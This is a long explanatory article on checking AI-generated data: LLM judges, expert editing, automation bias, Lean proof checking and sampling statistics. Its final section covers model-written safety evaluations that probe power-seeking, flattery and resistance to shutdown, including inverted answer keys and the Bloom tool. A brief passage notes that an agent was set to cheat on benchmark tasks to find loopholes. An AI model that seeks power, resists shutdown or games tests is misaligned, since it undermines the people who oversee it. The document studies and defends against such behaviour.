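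For the final test, Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs in which a researcher was highly confident after the discussion and had scored one proposal at least two points above the other. These pairs should be easy to judge, and the team estimates that other researchers would agree with the labels 77% of the time. The best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, agreed with 60% of the labels, and the others ranged down to about 41%. With so few pairs, each score is uncertain by about 10 points either way, so even Fable 5 was only just distinguishable from guessing. Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were among the best models on general tests of AI agents.

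The models had two faults. Swapping the order of the proposals changed the probability they assigned to their chosen one by up to 25 percentage points. They also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question, although their instructions included a rubric against focusing on this. On the 18 pairs where both proposals answered the same question, hiding the question raised accuracy by 17 points.

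That second fault matters for pipelines because they often have to choose between candidates written for the same prompt. Fable 5 was right on 69% of the 74 pairs that came from different questions. Its overall score was 60%, which implies that it was right on only about a quarter of the 18 pairs from the same question. That is a bad sign, although 18 pairs are too few for a precise figure.

The result calls for caution because the labels measure what ten researchers preferred, and nobody carried out the proposals to see which would have worked. A commenter on *TASTE* at the online forum LessWrong objected that the researchers had only about ten minutes for each proposal, while the models used little text to reason and couldn't search the web. More reasoning helped Fable 5, which scored 48% at its lowest effort setting and 60% at its highest, but it didn't reliably help the other models.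 Opus 4.6 had also filtered the proposals before any researcher saw them. If it removed the ones that models can recognise as bad, the remaining differences would be especially hard for another model to detect. A second LLM judge in a pipeline faces the same difficulty.

Models do much better when they can test their ideas. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) gave models and human experts eight open-ended problems in AI research. Both groups designed experiments, which a separate coding agent ran, and used the results to decide what to try next. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient with computing time as the best expert attempts (plausible range 1.15 to 4.37). In this setup, a model that chooses a poor experiment soon gets a poor result and can change course. A judge that only reads a proposal gets no such feedback, and neither does one that reads a reply to a hateful message,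 unless an expert also reads the reply.

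## What do the experts at the end add, and what do they miss?

Experts can repair a draft that a filter could only pass or discard. Martone and colleagues measured how much repair unfiltered drafts need. Their author model, GPT-4o mini, wrote three replies to each of 108 messages that contained both hate and misinformation. One reply followed fact-checkers' rules and drew on a fact-checking article, one followed NGO rules and drew on an NGO report, and one combined the two. Eleven fact-checkers and 12 NGO operators split the 324 replies so that only one expert saw each.

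The experts needed 44 hours in total. The researchers had already spent about five person-months collecting sources, agreeing on guidelines and writing the messages, so the expert stage was a small part of the human work.

One message said that even Obama thought it unfair to let people into the country without checks. The draft reply said that he had indeed expressed concerns but didn't think securing the borders was enough, and it ended with a sentence about what immigrants contribute. The fact-checker added that Obama had said this in 2005, as a senator, and deleted the last sentence because it didn't fit the fact-checkers' guidelines.

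| Type of reply | Who edited it | Replies | Changed | HTER, all replies | HTER, changed replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fact-checkers' rules | Fact-checkers | 108 | 45% | 0.22 | 0.47 |
| NGO rules | NGO operators | 108 | 73% | 0.26 | 0.36 |
| Combined | Fact-checkers | 32 | 44% | 0.13 | 0.29 |
| Combined | NGO operators | 76 | 68% | 0.24 | 0.35 |

The experts left about 40% of the replies unchanged. In WANLI, where people mainly had to choose a label, they revised only 3.54% of the pairs they kept. NGO operators made changes far more often than fact-checkers. The fairest comparison is between their edits to the combined replies, because both professions worked on the same type of text. The gap there was about 25 percentage points, but fact-checkers reviewed only 32 of these replies, so it could plausibly be anything from 4 to 45 points. Fact-checkers changed fewer than half of the replies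 written to their own rules, but they nearly rewrote the ones they changed.

To test whether the edits improved the drafts, the researchers took 78 pairs of drafts and edited versions with an HTER of at least 0.39. Six volunteers with graduate-level training compared the versions without knowing which was which. Two volunteers judged each of 21 pairs and one judged each of the rest, for 99 judgements in all. They preferred the edited version 68 times to 31 for following the guidelines, 64 to 35 for precise and complete information, and 63 to 36 for naturalness.

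That preference is clear but modest, given that these were the replies experts had changed most. When two volunteers compared the same pair, they agreed 62% of the time about the guidelines. They would have agreed 56% of the time if each had picked the edited version 68% of the time regardless of the pair. They agreed only 48% of the time on naturalness. So the volunteers generally liked the experts' editing but hardly agreed on which edits had helped. Martone and colleagues didn't run this comparison on lightly edited replies. A later survey of 37 crowd workers covered only edited versions, so it isn't clear whether the editing made the replies more convincing to ordinary readers.

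Experts also removed some of the author model's repeated phrasing. GPT-4o mini often used the phrase "it's important to recognize". NGO operators often cut it, and their editing lowered the repetition rate of the combined replies from 5.8 to 4.6. Fact-checkers left it in more often, and the repetition rate of their combined replies hardly changed (4.8 before editing, 4.9 after). Martone and colleagues think the fact-checkers were less sensitive to the phrase because it was rarer in the replies written to their own rules. A stock phrase looks harmless in a single reply and becomes annoying only after an expert has seen it many times.

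The study doesn't show how many of the unchanged replies deserved to pass. Some may have contained mistakes that their only reader overlooked.

### Finding out what the question was

In December 2025, Google DeepMind ran a similar pipeline on mathematics, but with a filter. Aletheia, a research agent built on the Gemini Deep Think model, spent a week on 700 problems from the mathematician Paul Erdős that an online database listed as open. Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026) explain in *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* that their team couldn't have evaluated answers to all 700, so a verifier inside Aletheia read the answers first. The verifier worked in ordinary language, like an LLM judge.

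| Stage | Number left |
|---|---|
| Problems attempted | 700 |
| Answers that the verifier passed | 212 |
| Answers left after a quick check by mathematicians | 27 |
| Correct answers to the intended problem | 13 |
| Answers that also seem to be new | 5 |

Most of the mathematicians who narrowed the 212 down to 27 weren't specialists in the relevant field, and they put speed ahead of accuracy. Domain experts then studied the 27 carefully and consulted outside colleagues when they weren't sure whether a result was new.

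Of the 212 answers that the verifier passed, 12 were too ambiguous to grade. Of the other 200, 137 were fundamentally wrong and 63 were technically correct, but only 13 of those 63 solved the problem Erdős meant. The verifier's precision was therefore 31.5% if every technically correct answer counts, and 6.5% if only solutions to the intended problem count. Its recall is unknown because the published grades don't cover the answers it rejected.

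Many of the remaining 50 valid answers depended on a misunderstanding of the problem. Some technical terms have several accepted meanings, and Aletheia hadn't received the list of conventions on the database's website. In other cases, a copying error or an omission had made the problem too easy. For problem 75, the database had correctly copied the wording from a paper by Erdős, but Erdős had misstated the problem in that paper. Aletheia's solution was correct and not trivial, but the team learned only from outside experts that it answered the wrong question.

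It was even harder to establish whether a result was new. An offhand remark in a 1981 paper had already answered Erdős problem 1089, apparently without its authors noticing. During the final investigation, the number of new solutions fell from nine to five. Feng and colleagues warn of "subconscious plagiarism", in which a model reproduces an argument from its training data without crediting anyone. Their experts thought none of the five new results would merit a research paper by itself.

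### What a proof checker settles

AI has become much better at mathematics since that run. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved Erdős's famous unit distance conjecture, and in July Claude Fable 5 found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in three dimensions. Many projects now also use a much stricter reviewer than Aletheia's, a proof assistant such as Lean. The author writes the proof as code, and a small program called the kernel checks that every step follows from the axioms.

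In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) used Lean to test five models on 68 open conjectures. Bloom, who runs the Erdős database, chose the problems he considered most interesting and difficult. Their checker accepts a proof only if it proves the exact statement they supplied, without extra assumptions. It also compares all the definitions with a trusted copy, so a model can't make a conjecture trivial by redefining one of its terms.

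If the checking software is sound, no invalid proof passes. Recall is below 100%, because a model can find a correct argument and still fail to express it in Lean. The argument may depend on standard results that Lean's library lacks, which the model must first prove in Lean.

With a limit of $300 per problem, a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra resolved two of the conjectures and the other four models resolved none. In additional attempts, some with larger budgets, GPT-6 Astra resolved three more, including a question that Erdős had worked on since 1931. The five models made 340 attempts in the main test, but people had only three proofs to read, all of them valid, though one had gone over budget. An ordinary-language verifier might also have passed dozens of plausible but wrong proofs.

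People still have to check that each formal statement matches the intended problem. Fifty of the 68 statements came from a public library. A program translated the other 18 into Lean, and Bloom checked each one. Without such a check, Lean would have accepted valid proofs of the misread problems that Aletheia solved. In an earlier project, one problem depended on the meaning of "density". An AI system proved the statement under one reading and disproved it under another, and a third reading remains open.

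Each statement needs this check only once, however many models then attempt it, so the human work per attempt falls as the number of attempts grows. But someone has to judge novelty and importance for every accepted proof. Jiang, Liang and colleagues (2026) make the same distinction in *From Solvers to Research*, a survey of AI systems for formal mathematics. The kernel establishes that a proof follows from the stated axioms, and experts have to decide whether the result is new and answers the right question.

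An accepted proof can also be hard to understand. GPT-6 Astra disproved one conjecture in all six of its attempts, and after a first look Adamczewski and Bloom thought the six proofs contained three distinct arguments. While trying to understand another proof, Bloom restated it in terms of lattices, which he found more natural. He and Adamczewski are confident that the five results are correct but say mathematicians haven't yet properly "digested" them.

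### How readily people accept a machine's suggestion

No program checks counter-narratives the way Lean checks proofs, so the expert has to find the mistakes too. A draft can make that harder, because it proposes an answer before the expert has thought of one. The expert may stay close to the first answer they see (*anchoring*) or trust the machine's output even when other information contradicts it (*automation bias*).

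Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, measured how much suggestions change people's judgements. In their main experiment, crowd workers read 200 quotes from conversations about Covid-19 and vaccination and marked which of 20 themes each quote contained. Five people labelled each quote, and a label counted if at least three of them chose it. Some workers had no help, while others saw labels suggested by GPT-4.

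| | No suggestions | With GPT-4's suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| Share of GPT-4's labels that the majority also chose | 40% | 81–87% |
| Average time per quote | 54 seconds | 66–79 seconds |
| GPT-4's F1 score when the majority's labels count as correct | 0.47 | 0.79 |
| Quotes labelled "basing decisions on data" | 4 | 19 |

(The last two rows compare unaided workers with those who saw the suggestions as plain text.)

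The suggestions saved no time, though workers spent some of the extra seconds answering a question about how helpful the suggestions were. Workers did about as well on comprehension checks with suggestions as without, so they weren't simply careless. The themes are also open to interpretation, so some of GPT-4's labels may have been reasonable ones that unaided readers missed. But someone studying the assisted labels would conclude that data mattered to nearly five times as many speakers as the unaided labels indicate.

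GPT-4's score rose from 0.47 to 0.79 although its labels hadn't changed. The same thing can happen when a team tests an LLM judge. If the experts see the judge's verdicts before giving their own, their verdicts will shift towards the judge's, and the judge will look more accurate than it is.

Researchers can measure which errors people miss by using a task with known answers. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 people to check greenhouse gas figures against tables from company reports. The participants thought an AI system had extracted the figures, but the researchers had planted the errors. People caught 82% of errors such as confused digits and about 77% of figures that belonged to a different year or category, but only 31% of errors that required an understanding of the reporting rules. The equivalent in a counter-narrative might be an argument that looks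 sound but answers a different accusation, which is much harder to notice than a spelling mistake.

Half of the participants had to enter the correct figure whenever they rejected one. They rejected fewer figures than the other half and missed more errors. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites this result in its discussion of automation bias. However, the extra work also discouraged them from rejecting correct figures, and their overall accuracy was slightly higher (68% versus 66%). In a pipeline where experts can approve text with one click but need several minutes to edit it, they probably face the same temptation to approve.

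Both experiments relied on crowd workers, and experts might be harder to mislead. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes a test by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with the help of AI suggestions, which were deliberately wrong in 12 of 40 cases. When the suggestion was wrong, inexperienced readers rated only 19.8% of cases correctly, down from 79.7% when it was right. Experience helped, but the accuracy of very experienced readers still fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

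The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) is more reassuring. Four of the studies it collected found no automation bias, and all four involved experts on tasks that matched their work. Several of the studies that did find it used Mechanical Turk workers, who had no stake in the outcome. But the radiologists were also experts at a familiar kind of task, so expertise doesn't always protect people. One possible reason for the difference is that radiologists have little to check a suggestion against when they read a mammogram, whereas Martone and colleagues' experts had a source document beside each draft.

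Experts may also overlook what a draft leaves out. *Ironies of Generative AI* (2024) reports that both expert and non-expert advertising writers were overconfident about AI drafts and didn't revise them thoroughly. It also cites a finding that law exams written with AI help were more likely to miss hidden issues. An AI reviewer may miss omissions too. For *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026), Litvak planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to several AI systems. The best system caught 71 errors, and all of them together caught 93. The seven that every system missed were places where Litvak had deleted information.

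### Does a good filter make experts less alert?

We can't answer this question from the 2020 trial, because its results don't show which of the pairs operators accepted were bad. The best evidence comes from people searching for something rare. In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026) analysed an experiment in which students sorted pictures of white blood cells into cancerous and healthy. The students missed 51% of the cancerous cells when only 10% of all the cells were cancerous, and a smaller share when cancerous cells were more common.

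A majority vote of seven students did slightly worse than a single student. Voting helps when each person is more likely to be right than wrong. If p is the chance that one person recognises a cancerous cell, and people judge independently, the chance that at least two out of three recognise it is

p³ + 3p²(1 − p),

which is lower than p whenever p is below 0.5.

A better filter makes bad candidates rarer, which should make experts more likely to miss the remaining ones. The effect may be small in the counter-narrative pipelines, because bad replies are still common there. Operators rejected 28% of the pairs even at the strict threshold in 2020. The effect matters more for a filter with a precision of 90% or higher. Research on aviation and other automated systems suggests the same effect. The *Survey of Human Models for Verification of Human-Machine Systems* (2023) notes that people miss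 more of a system's failures when the system is more reliable.

Some of this is sensible, since there is less reason to search a draft that is probably fine. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, calculates how much checking is worthwhile. Suppose a share q of drafts contains an error, and finding an error takes κ minutes on average. The chance of missing an error after V minutes of checking is e^(−V/κ). Fixing an error takes R minutes if the expert finds it, but costs c minutes later if it gets out. The expected cost of a draft is then

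V + q·(1 − e^(−V/κ))·R + q·e^(−V/κ)·c.

Checking should stop when another minute would save less than a minute of later trouble. If any checking is worthwhile, the share of drafts that still go out with an error at that point is

q·e^(−V/κ) = κ / (c − R).

The right-hand side doesn't contain q, so a better filter saves the expert time but doesn't reduce the number of errors left in the drafts that go out. In Lijo's example, an error takes 5 minutes to find, 10 to fix and 600 to deal with later if the expert misses it. If 20% of drafts contain an error, the expert should check each draft for about 16 minutes. If a filter reduces that share to 5%, 9 minutes are enough. In both cases, 0.85% of drafts go out with an error.

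The danger is that an expert will trust the filter too much. In the same example, checking isn't worthwhile if fewer than 0.85% of drafts contain an error. An expert who believes the rate is 0.5% when it is really 5% will approve every draft, including those with errors, and will look very productive.

Lijo tested this with AI reviewers checking business briefs of nine figures each. Reviewers told that the error rate was a tenth of its true value checked seven fewer figures per brief than those told the true rate, and they let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs, compared with none at the true rate. People may react less strongly than a model that follows its instructions, but it seems wise to give experts a measured error rate instead of a general assurance that the filter works well.

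### Keeping experts alert

One countermeasure is to plant items with known answers among the real ones. Epping and colleagues tested this with 290 people on DiagnosUs, a website where people compete for small prizes by labelling medical images. A third of the images came with immediate feedback. Among the other two thirds, the proportion of cancerous cells was 20% throughout the test. When 20% of the feedback images also showed cancerous cells, people missed 35% to 40% of the cancerous cells and wrongly flagged 10% to 15% of the healthy ones. When half of the feedback images showed cancerous cells, people missed fewer cancerous cells but flagged more healthy ones.

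A pipeline could get the same effect by adding some bad drafts to the experts' queue and telling them afterwards which ones they missed. The experts would probably also reject more good drafts, but that is a serious loss only when good drafts are hard to replace.

Planted errors also give an estimate of how many errors get past the experts. If the experts catch 15 of 20 planted errors and 30 real ones, they are probably catching about 75%, so there were about 40 real errors and about 10 are left. But with only 20 planted errors, the true catch rate could be anywhere from 53% to 89%. The planted errors must be as hard to spot as the real ones. In Beck and colleagues' experiment, people caught 82% of confused digits but only 31% of conceptual errors, so a test with only confused digits would have overestimated how many conceptual errors they catch.

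Having two experts review each item has the same weakness as adding a second LLM judge, because a suggestion shown to both experts can mislead them both. In Schroeder and colleagues' experiment, all five workers chose 8% of GPT-4's labels when they worked unaided and 38% when the interface had already highlighted those labels.

The second expert should therefore see neither the first expert's decision nor the filter's score. In *WhoSaidIt* (2026), a project that labelled text in several languages, annotators similarly made their own judgements before they saw the model's, and an expert then settled the disagreements. Seeing the model's labels afterwards was still useful, because they included some examples that people had overlooked. However, a second review would have doubled Martone and colleagues' 44 hours of expert time.

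The evidence for hiding the filter's score is indirect, because none of these experiments compared experts who saw a score with experts who didn't. *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (2026) cites research in which people relied less on a faulty AI answer if they had to engage with the problem first, although this took more effort. It also cites a finding that explanations can make people rely on an AI system whether or not it is right. An LLM judge's written reasons should therefore also stay hidden until the expert has decided. Before reading the draft, the expert could note what a good reply to the message would need to say.

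*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathologists' use of AI advice, describes how to measure automation bias with the same procedure. The expert gives a judgement, sees the machine's advice and then gives a final answer. The measure is how often wrong advice leads the expert to abandon a correct judgement.

Two simpler remedies have less support. Beck and colleagues offered a bonus to the most accurate 10% of participants, but it made no difference, perhaps because it was only 75 pence. Telling people that the suggestions came from an AI didn't help much either, since workers in Schroeder and colleagues' study adopted most of GPT-4's labels whether or not they knew the source.

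### The human cost of checking

As models write more, checking takes up a growing share of the work. With the Erdős problems, there were plenty of candidate answers but little expert time to check them. Feng and colleagues object that claims about AI accelerating mathematics are often based only on the successes and leave out the time people spend checking answers, tracking down subtle errors and searching the literature for earlier solutions. The team is optimistic that the balance will improve.

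Checking also limits how much time a better author can save. Lijo illustrates this with GDPval, a set of professional tasks on which OpenAI tests its models. OpenAI announced that models could do the tasks roughly 100 times faster than experts. But when an expert reviews every output and redoes the failures, the speedup from GPT-5, a 2025 model, is 1.12 to 1.39 times. Even if GPT-5 never failed, review time would limit the speedup to 3.6 times.

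Reading abusive text can distress the people who review it. Judging by the published acceptance rates, the three students in Fanton and colleagues' six-month loop read nearly 8,000 exchanges, each containing a hateful message, to approve about 4,100. Martone and colleagues took the minimal precaution of warning their survey participants about the content in advance, but they measured the experts' time and edits, not their distress. A team that records minutes per accepted item could also record how many abusive messages each person reads, set a daily limit and let people stop without losing pay.

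The pipeline's design also affects how much abuse people have to read. A classifier can discard garbled or needlessly vicious candidates before anyone reads them, whereas the non-expert reviewers of 2020 had to read everything. Double review means two people read each message instead of one. Planted errors needn't add new abuse, because a team can attach a faulty reply to a hateful message the expert has already seen.

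## How much of the output must experts check as volume grows?

Most of the counter-narrative projects produced a few thousand items, so people could read everything that reached them. That would be impractical if a million items passed the filter, since reading them at one minute each would take an expert nearly 17,000 hours. The table uses these figures and lists the options from most to least oversight.

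| What experts read | Expert hours | Errors they can find | Errors that stay hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every item | 16,700 | Any error an expert can recognise | Those the experts overlook |
| Items on which reviewers disagree or are unsure (say 11%) | 1,800 | Errors that made at least some reviewers hesitate | Errors that all the reviewers share |
| A random sample (say 3,000) | 50 | Common kinds of error, and how frequent they are | Rare errors, and most individual bad items |
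| Only the labels that train or calibrate the filter (say 500) | 8 | The filter's mistakes on the text it started with | Anything that changes later |
| Nothing | 0 | Those that cause trouble after release | All the others |

Even the first option doesn't guarantee clean data. Terminal-Bench 2.0 tests how well AI agents use a computer's command line. The blogger jonathanpgabor notes in *Every Benchmark is Broken* that each task received an average of three hours of human review. The benchmark's makers also had an AI agent try to cheat on every task to find loopholes, and they still acknowledge that flaws may remain.

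### Checking only the disputed items

*SynthAVE* (Scarinci, Negri and colleagues, 2026) tested the second option on 12,726 product descriptions. Each came with a claim about the product and a label showing whether the description supported the claim, contradicted it or left it open. For example, a wall clock's description didn't mention an alarm, so it left open the claim that the clock had none.

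The program that generated the items also labeled them. Then 21 LLM judges (seven models with three prompts each) voted on what each label should be. For 11,310 items, the majority agreed with the program's label, and the researchers accepted it without human review. One expert decided the labels for the other 1,416.

| Who was right about the disputed label, according to the expert | Items | Share |
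|---|---|---|
| The panel | 786 | 56% |
| The generator | 470 | 33% |
| Neither | 160 | 11% |

The table is calculated from the published totals. If the panel had simply overruled the generator, it would have corrected 786 labels and spoiled 470 correct ones. It was better at finding doubtful labels than at replacing them. About 67% of the labels it disputed were wrong. (The paper also gives a figure of 98% for this, which doesn't fit its own counts.)

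The panel's headline rate of agreement with experts was 95.0%, calculated over 786 disputed items and 11,310 undisputed ones. This figure counts every undisputed item as confirmed by an expert, although experts read only 400 of them.

Those 400 are the best evidence about the errors this method misses. The first expert found no errors in the 100 items on which all 21 judges had agreed, and 12 errors (4%) in the 300 on which the vote was split. Items with split votes made up 59% of the undisputed items, so the estimated error rate is 0.59 × 4%, or 2.4%, which is about 270 wrong labels among the 11,310. Scarinci and colleagues therefore estimate that 97.9% of the final labels are correct, with a range of 96.7% to 99.0%.

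The true range is wider than the published one, which leaves out possible errors among the unanimous items. Finding no errors in 100 of them is still compatible with an error rate of 3%, or nearly 140 more wrong labels. A second expert, who relabelled the same 400 items without seeing the first expert's answers, would have overturned only five labels, which implies about 110 errors instead of 270. The paper reports that the two experts disagreed on just five items, but if one overturned 12 labels and the other five, they must have disagreed on at least seven.

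Even so, checking the disputed items was an efficient use of expert time. The expert read 1.5 disputed items for each wrong label found, and would have to read about 42 undisputed items to find one. The remaining errors are the ones the judges share, and the researchers estimate that the 21 judges were worth only about 2.6 independent votes.

The published validation cost of $290.50 covers 267,246 calls to the language models, one for each pairing of judge and item, but not expert time. If the expert spent two minutes on each disputed item, the work took 47 hours and would cost more than the models at any wage above about $6 an hour.

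In *DT-Guard*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) used disagreement between labels to decide which training samples for a guardrail model needed expert review. They had the language model GLM-5.1 relabel 1.9 million samples as safe, unsafe or borderline. If its label matched the existing one, they kept the sample without human review. If not, the model judged the sample three more times. Experts checked the new label only when all three verdicts agreed, and a split vote automatically made the sample "borderline". The final dataset has 811,897 samples.

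The experts therefore never saw the samples for which the model's judgments kept changing. Some of those are probably ambiguous, but others may be clearly harmful requests with wording that the model handles inconsistently. Labeling these requests borderline trains the guardrail to misjudge them too.

### Escalating when a judge is unsure

When a single judge reads each text once, a pipeline can use its confidence instead of disagreement. *Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) shows how to choose a confidence threshold so that the judge's decisions above it agree with people's at least a chosen percentage of the time, such as 90%. The judges in the paper chose the better of two texts, but the method also works for accepting or rejecting candidates.

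1. People label a random sample of items. Most of the experiments used 500.
2. The judge labels the same items and gives a confidence score for each.
3. Starting with a very high threshold, count how many of the judge's decisions above it disagree with people's. From that count, calculate the highest true rate of disagreement that is still plausible.
4. Lower the threshold step by step, and stop just before the plausible rate exceeds the limit.

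In this invented example, the limit is 10% disagreement:

| Confidence threshold | Items above it | Disagreements | Observed rate | Highest plausible rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 100 | 4 | 4.0% | 7.8% |
| 0.90 | 200 | 12 | 6.0% | 8.8% |
| 0.80 | 300 | 25 | 8.3% | 10.8% |

The method picks 0.90 because the observed rate at 0.80, though also below 10%, could be low by chance. In a test on chatbot answers with a target of 85% agreement, GPT-4 met the target in only 54% of runs when the researchers relied on observed rates. The full method, with three judges, met it in 91%.

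Formally, if λ is the threshold, the method guarantees that

P(judge agrees with people | confidence ≥ λ) ≥ 1 − α

with probability at least 1 − δ. Here α is the limit on disagreement and δ is the risk of drawing a misleading sample of labels. Both are 0.1 in the example, so the "highest plausible rate" is one that the true rate will exceed in at most 10% of samples.

Items below the threshold go to a stronger judge, which has its own threshold. In an author-reviewer pipeline, experts would check whatever the last judge leaves undecided. In the same chatbot test, three models that are now old (Mistral-7B, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4) together decided 63% of the items, so experts would have read the other 37%. The judges tended to leave undecided the items that people also agreed on less often (82% agreement, against 90% for the rest).

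The guarantee holds only on average, so all the disagreements could involve the same dialect or the same dangerous topic. A team that cares about a particular group of items has to calibrate on that group separately, which takes more labels.

### When the author changes

The guarantee also assumes that the labelled sample and the later items come from the same source. A new author, with its own kinds of mistakes, breaks that assumption.

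Jung and colleagues tested a mild version of this. They calibrated their judges on answers from one group of chatbots and tested them on answers from another. The judges met the target in more than 90% of runs at every target tested, from 70% to 90% agreement. However, the share of items they decided fell from 63% to 55% with a target of 85%, and was only 32% with a target of 90%. This is reassuring, but the researchers split the chatbots at random, so the second group wasn't systematically newer or better than the first, and upgrading an author is usually a bigger change.

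Other evidence is less encouraging. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) tested judges that decide whether a chatbot's answer is harmful. Judges that had done well on one model's answers did worse on other models' answers, and many came close to random guessing. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) explains how this can happen even when the prompts stay the same. For instance, a new author might write longer answers, and if the judge gives longer answers higher scores, a score of 8 no longer indicates the same quality. The paper recommends labelling some of the new author's output to check whether the judge's calibrated scores are still right on average. If they aren't, it recommends recalibrating or making no claims about quality. *SHIFT-JEV* (2026) cites a similar finding for formal guarantees, which failed after such changes unless someone verified them again.

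A pass rate won't reveal the problem. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) simulates a judge that passes 90% of good answers and 30% of bad ones. If that judge passes 60% of everything, the true share of good answers is

(0.60 − 0.30) / (0.90 − 0.30) = 50%.

Suppose a new author also gets half of its answers right, but the judge passes half of its wrong ones. The pass rate rises to 70%, and the same formula estimates that 67% of the answers are right, even though only half are. Detecting this error requires new human labels, but not many if the problem is large. If 5% of the items that pass are bad, a random sample of 60 will include at least one bad item about 95% of the time.

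### What a random sample can rule out

Suppose experts read 300 random items and find no errors. If 1% of all items were bad, the chance of finding none in the sample would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. The experts can therefore be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 1%. In general, when a random sample of n items contains no errors, the 95% upper limit on the error rate is about 3/n. If the 300 items include one error, the limit rises to 1.6%, and with three errors, to 2.6%.

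This limit barely depends on the size of the dataset, which makes sampling attractive at high volume. But a 1% error rate means 100 bad items in a dataset of 10,000 and 10,000 in a dataset of a million. If each bad item does harm, the sample has to grow with the dataset.

| To rule out this many bad items in a million | Random items to read without finding an error | Hours at a minute each |
|---|---|---|
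| 10,000 | 300 | 5 |
| 1,000 | 3,000 | 50 |
| 100 | 30,000 | 500 |
| 10 | 259,000 | 4,300 |
| 1 | 950,000 | 15,800 |

These figures also hold only if experts recognise every error they read. If they catch only three quarters of those errors, each limit on the error rate rises by a third.

Random sampling is a poor way to find rare, serious errors. If one counter-narrative in 10,000 endorses violence, a random sample of 300 has about a 3% chance of including at least one. Experts would have to check about 30,000 to have a 95% chance.

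A targeted search can find violent replies with far fewer checks than a random sample. For example, a list of violent words or a second classifier might pick out 2% of the dataset that contains 80% of the violent replies. If one reply in 250 there is violent, checking about 750 random items from that part gives a 95% chance of finding at least one. The team still needs a random sample of the whole dataset because the search misses the other 20% of violent replies. It should keep the two sets of results separate because the error rate in the targeted part is a poor estimate of the rate in the whole dataset.

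Experts also need to check a sample of rejected items, since checks on passed items can't measure recall. The filter in the first example passed 400 of 1,000 candidates and discarded 60 good ones. If it processed a million candidates at the same rates, it would discard 60,000 good items. An expert who checked 300 random rejects would find about 30 good ones. From that sample, the plausible range is that 7% to 13% of all rejects are good, or roughly 40,000 to 80,000 items. Those 30 might also show whether the filter tends to reject a particular kind of reply.

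### Safety tests written by models

Developers of AI models test whether a model tends to seek power, flatter users or resist being shut down, but writing such tests by hand is slow. In 2022, Perez and colleagues had language models write many of them for *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations*. The part of their collection about risks from advanced AI has 24,500 multiple-choice questions in 16 categories.

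*Improving Model Written Evals for AI Safety Benchmarking*, the result of a 2024 training programme for AI safety researchers, describes how that part was made and what was wrong with it. People wrote about a third of the questions. A model wrote the rest, one at a time, from a few examples. A second call to a model then decided which answer showed the behaviour in question, and crowd workers spot-checked the results. The reviewers of 2024 found serious faults:

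- The answer keys for two whole categories, power-seeking and wealth-seeking, were the wrong way round.
- Some answers contained hints, such as "(CORRECT)" or "(DON'T PICK THIS)".
- Some questions appeared more than ten times, and some items had answers but no question.

The human-written and model-written questions also gave very different results. Claude 3 Haiku, a small model from 2024, chose the power-seeking answer to 25% of the human-written questions and 88% of the model-written ones. An inverted answer key could account for much of that gap, since it would turn a true rate of 12% into 88%. The post doesn't make clear whether its authors corrected the key before running the test. But this model's results on the two kinds of question also differed in other categories, by an average of 23 percentage points.

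These faults need different checks. A simple program can find duplicates and stray words like "CORRECT". Hints in unusual wording are rare, so a small random sample will probably miss them. An inverted key is the easiest to catch, because anyone who compares a few questions in each category with the key should notice it. The crowd workers may have checked only whether the questions made sense.

The 2024 project also tried a targeted check called *limit testing*, in which a model answers each question in the most power-seeking way it can, and then in the least power-seeking way. If the answer doesn't change, the question may be confusing or mislabelled, and a person should look at it. The project used an LLM judge to remove any of its own new questions that scored below 7 out of 10, but saved the rejects so people could check them later.

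The human-written questions weren't a reliable standard either. The LLM judge gave them an average of 7.2 and the original model-written ones 8.1. But the judge also missed some problems, and the high average for questions with so many known faults is a reason to doubt its scores.

More recent tools generate whole conversations. *Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) describes one from Anthropic that starts from a researcher's description of a behaviour. A model works out what to look for and invents situations that might provoke the behaviour. It then plays the user, and any software tools, in a conversation with the model under test. Finally, a judge scores the conversation from 1 to 10, and a conversation that scores at least 7 counts as showing the behaviour.

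The researchers checked the judge against 40 conversations they had scored by hand. Claude Opus 4.1's scores had a correlation of 0.86 with the human scores, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's had a correlation of 0.75. With only 40 conversations, the true correlation for Opus 4.1 could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.74 to 0.93. The conversations covered 12 behaviours, with three or four for each, so the check can't show whether the judge is reliable for any particular behaviour. The researchers had also adjusted the judge's instructions to fix mistakes these two models made during development, which probably raised the correlations.

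For comparison, the tests published with the tool cover four behaviours in 16 models, with 300 conversations for each combination. That makes 19,200 conversations.

A second check needed no human scores. The researchers instructed models to behave in ten unusual ways, such as defending the moral worth of objects, and tested whether the tool could distinguish them from the same models without those instructions. It succeeded for nine, all but self-promotion. When the researchers read those conversations, they found that the ordinary model promoted itself about as often. This is a good test of whether the tool can detect obvious behaviours, but a real tendency may be much weaker than an instructed one.

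The choice of author also affected the results. When GPT-5 conducted the conversations instead of Opus 4.1, one of the planted behaviours, growing ever more cheerful, hardly appeared, and the gap between the altered and ordinary models fell from about six points to one. A low score can therefore mean that the author didn't provoke the behaviour. An expert who checked only the judge's scores would miss this, so experts should also read some of the scenarios to check whether they give the behaviour a fair chance to appear.

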